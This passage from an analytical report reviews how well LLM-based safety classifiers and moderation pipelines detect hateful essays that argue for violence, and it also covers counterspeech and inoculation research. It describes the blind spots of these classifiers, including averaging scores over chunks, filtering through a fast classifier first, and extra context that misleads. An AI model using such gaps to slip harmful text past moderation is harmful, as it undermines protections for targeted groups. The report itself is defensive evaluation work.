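| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2% | 16.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 76.8% | 43.5% |

Average detection fell further on two subtler sets of texts, to 33 and 21 per cent. The systems did worst on hostility about politics and social class, which most resembles legitimate debate.

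Some of the apparent misses may have been correct decisions. Trained annotators reviewed 500 examples of each type and agreed that 85 per cent of the basic reasoned texts conveyed a hostile view, but only 64 per cent of the subtlest ones. A classifier that always agreed with the annotators would therefore have scored about 85 per cent on the basic set, which is still much higher than the actual scores.

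A more serious limitation is that the main test contained no harmless texts, so a program that called everything hateful would have scored 100 per cent. Gemma 3 4B's high score could mean that it can identify reasoned hostility, or that it tends to flag any mention of a minority.

Su and colleagues also tested why models miss these texts. When they added the unstated step in the argument, Qwen3 4B's detection rate on the subtlest texts rose from 23 to 92 per cent. They conclude that models can recognise hostility but often fail to work out what a text implies. This is plausible, but the added step usually states the hostility openly, so part of the rise may only show that models are good at detecting explicit hate.

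These texts don't state their conclusions, whereas an essay advocating mass harm eventually says that violence is right. At least one passage in such an essay should therefore be easier to detect than anything in the subtlest set, provided the system reads that passage and gives it enough weight.

### Whole essays

A platform that checks a long text in pieces has to decide how to combine the scores. According to the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI recommends sending text to its moderation service in pieces of about 2,000 characters, so a 1,000-word essay would make about three. Suppose the first two pieces describe a social problem and score 0.1 each, while the third calls for killing and scores 0.9. The average is 0.37, so a platform that used the average with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the essay. Using the highest score would catch it but would also produce more false alarms.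 If the service wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless pieces, and its errors were independent, the platform would flag about 3 per cent of harmless three-piece essays and 10 per cent of harmless ten-piece ones.

Scoring each part of a message separately and taking the highest score can still miss a hateful argument if every part looks innocent. *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026) uses 227 long argumentative messages from a white supremacist forum that people had judged hateful. In some of them, no claim or premise is hateful when read alone, so a classifier has to assess the whole message to detect the hateful argument.

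Extra text can mislead a classifier. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), researchers added background information to social media posts before classifying them. The additions caused the classifier to flag 187 harmless posts and miss 158 hateful ones, apparently because it treated the longer text as description. An essay that surrounds its hateful claims with history and statistics might have a similar effect.

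The closest published test to the subject here comes from Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* They were concerned that automatic marking software might reward a well-written racist essay. Their collection contains 190 harmful and 100 acceptable machine-written essays on 50 sensitive topics from an English exam. They asked five language models to label each essay "argumentative" or "harmful":

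| Model | Harmful essays detected | Acceptable essays wrongly called harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 9% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 46% | 5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 42% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 3% |

GPT-4-turbo missed more than half of the harmful essays, even though the researchers had kept only those on which they all agreed. Mistral wrote most of the essays and was the worst at recognising them. Existing marking programs and language models also tended to overlook the harmful content when marking the essays.

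The choice of labels may have made the models look worse than they are. A harmful essay can also be argumentative, so a model that labeled a well-structured racist essay "argumentative" described it accurately but was marked wrong. It would have been fairer to ask separately whether the essay argued a case and whether it was harmful. The team also defined harm broadly enough to include morally questionable views, so the results do not isolate essays that call for violence. The version of GPT-4-turbo tested dates from April 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

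In *Beyond the pale* (2026), researchers used models to search AI training data for extremist writing, then read a sample of what the models had flagged. Each model found extremist texts but also flagged some that the researchers judged not to be extremist. The study involved texts of up to about four pages.

### Classifiers that apply a written policy

Developers train a traditional classifier on thousands of labelled examples. The examples don't include the policy behind the labels, so the classifier has to infer the rules from patterns in the text. If nearly all the hateful examples contain insults, it may learn to detect insults.

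Some newer classifiers take a written rule as input along with the text. ShieldGemma, which Google built on its Gemma 2 model, estimates the probability that the text breaks the rule. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), it calculates this from the relative probabilities of answering "Yes" and "No", with a threshold of 0.5. ShieldGemma gives no reasons, so a moderator can't see which part of the text affected the decision.

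In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that reason about a policy before they classify a text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the operator supplies the policy with each text and can read the model's reasoning. The operator can therefore change the rules by editing the policy instead of training a new classifier.

Giving a model a written policy should work well for hateful text that is presented as an argument, because the policy can classify a case for killing a group as hateful however politely someone makes it, and can exempt quotation, history and criticism. There is some evidence that such wording helps. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* reports that models made fewer mistakes when the definition included the point that some offensive statements are not hateful, or that hate can take the form of irony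 and coded language. But adding a definition also made Llama 3 flag more harmless text.

The published results for gpt-oss-safeguard are mixed and don't cover long arguments. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was 46.3 per cent accurate when applying several policies at once, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning. These figures sound worse than they are, because an answer counted as correct only if the model was right about every policy. A model that was right 77 per cent of the time on each of three unrelated policies would get all three right only 46 per cent of the time. On a public set of moderation examples from 2022, the larger model's F1 score was 82.9 per cent. OpenAI did not report separate classification results for hate.

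Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, tested the larger safeguard model alongside a classifier of their own that learns its policy in training. The test covered 14 kinds of harm in conversations with chat assistants. The table shows how much each system caught when it could flag at most 5 or 10 per cent of the safe items:

| Limit on false alarms | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b: requests | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b: replies | Iris: requests | Iris: replies |
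|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.3% | 31.0% | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| 10% | 70.4% | 63.7% | 88.6% | 97.5% |

The safeguard model caught twice as many harmful replies at the looser limit. Models that reason before giving a verdict tend to produce scores mostly close to 0 or 1, so an operator who raises the threshold to avoid a few more false alarms may lose many correct flags. Iris's scores are more evenly spread, which makes the threshold easier to adjust.

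Iris also caught 56 of the 59 replies containing hate or harassment when false alarms were limited to 5 per cent. That is a good result, but the sample is small, and Iris has an advantage because its makers built the benchmark around their own policy. A 5 per cent false alarm rate would also be far too high for the million-post example. A filter that caught 950 of the 1,000 hateful posts would also flag nearly 50,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be below 2 per cent.

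OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about every post is also slow and takes a lot of computing power. For some of its recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16 per cent of its total computing power on safety reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it reduces this load by using a small, fast classifier to pick out relevant content and a reasoning model to review only that content.

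This arrangement could work badly for politely worded hatred, because the reasoning model checks only what the fast classifier flags. If the fast classifier flagged half of the hateful essays and the reasoning model detected 90 per cent of those, the two together would catch only 45 per cent. An operator would need to set the fast classifier's threshold very low, or train it on examples of hatred presented as reasoned argument.

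Nobody appears to have published a test of gpt-oss-safeguard on essays that argue for violence. Such a test would need harmful essays and a larger number of acceptable ones on the same subjects, including histories, news analysis and criticism of propaganda. Without the acceptable essays, a classifier could achieve a high detection rate by flagging everything on those subjects.

### Replying to hateful posts

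People can also answer hate speech in public, which researchers call counterspeech. This leaves the original text up, so a mistaken reply does less damage than a mistaken deletion.

Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, tested it on Twitter between November 2021 and January 2022. They found xenophobic tweets by users who were probably in the United States and randomly assigned the senders to one of four kinds of reply or to no reply:

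- a request to imagine reading the tweet as a member of the group it attacked
- a reminder of a time when someone had attacked the sender online, with a comparison to how the group must feel
- a message saying that such tweets hurt a friend or colleague from the group
- a simple expression of disapproval

The researchers replied within 24 hours from accounts with invented identities and checked the results four weeks later. The analysis covered 2,102 tweets, each from a different user. The first three replies all encourage the sender to take the group's perspective, so the researchers combined them:

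| Outcome | No reply | Disapproval | Perspective-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who deleted the tweet | 5.1% | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| Average likes for the tweet | 1.98 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Xenophobic share of the sender's later tweets | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The most reliable result is the effect of perspective-taking on deletions, about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. The drop in likes is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Neither kind of reply had a significant effect on later xenophobic tweets, and disapproval had no significant effect on any outcome in the table.

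Few senders showed signs of changing their minds. Of the 418 replies the researchers received, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hostility or attacked the account, and 225 were neutral. Someone may delete a tweet out of embarrassment without changing their opinion.

The team's measure of later hate would also miss polite hostility. A tweet counted as xenophobic only if it contained a word from a list and Perspective gave it at least a 50 per cent chance of being severely toxic. If a sender had responded to criticism by expressing the same views more politely, the team would have recorded an improvement.

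The experiment tested replies to short tweets, not machine-written essays, and the researchers excluded posts that were likely to come from bots. Perspective-taking may also work less well against an essay. A person who has insulted someone on impulse may regret it when reminded that other people have feelings. But a propagandist who has generated and posted a careful argument did so deliberately, and an automated account has no feelings to appeal to.

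Counterspeech might still influence the readers of an essay, who matter more than its author. An appeal to empathy would leave the essay's factual claims unanswered, so a useful reply would probably need to address those too. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who found that a second conversation with GPT-4o could undo the false beliefs created by the first. Everyone in that experiment who had heard the false claims also received the correction, whereas many people on a social network would see only the essay.

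### Warning readers in advance

One approach is to warn people about hateful arguments before they encounter them. Psychologists call this inoculation, a term from William McGuire's work in the 1960s. Readers learn that someone may try to persuade them, then see a weak version of the argument and an answer to it. This is meant to help them recognise the stronger version later and have a reply ready.

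A warning about advocacy of mass harm could explain a persuasive technique instead of rebutting one claim. For example, it could show how accusation in a mirror makes killing a minority look like self-defence. Such an explanation would apply to any target group and to texts written by people or machines. It would also help with essays that a classifier misses.

It is unclear how well a short warning would protect readers against a long essay from a current model. A reader who recognises one trick may still be impressed by dozens of factual claims, especially as people are poor at judging which are false. The people most at risk may also ignore a warning from a government or technology company they distrust, so the messenger could matter as much as the content.

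A warning that teaches people to be suspicious of alarming claims about a group may also lead them to dismiss an accurate report of a crime or a real threat. A good experiment would therefore show participants both propaganda and honest reporting, and check whether the warning helped them tell the two apart.
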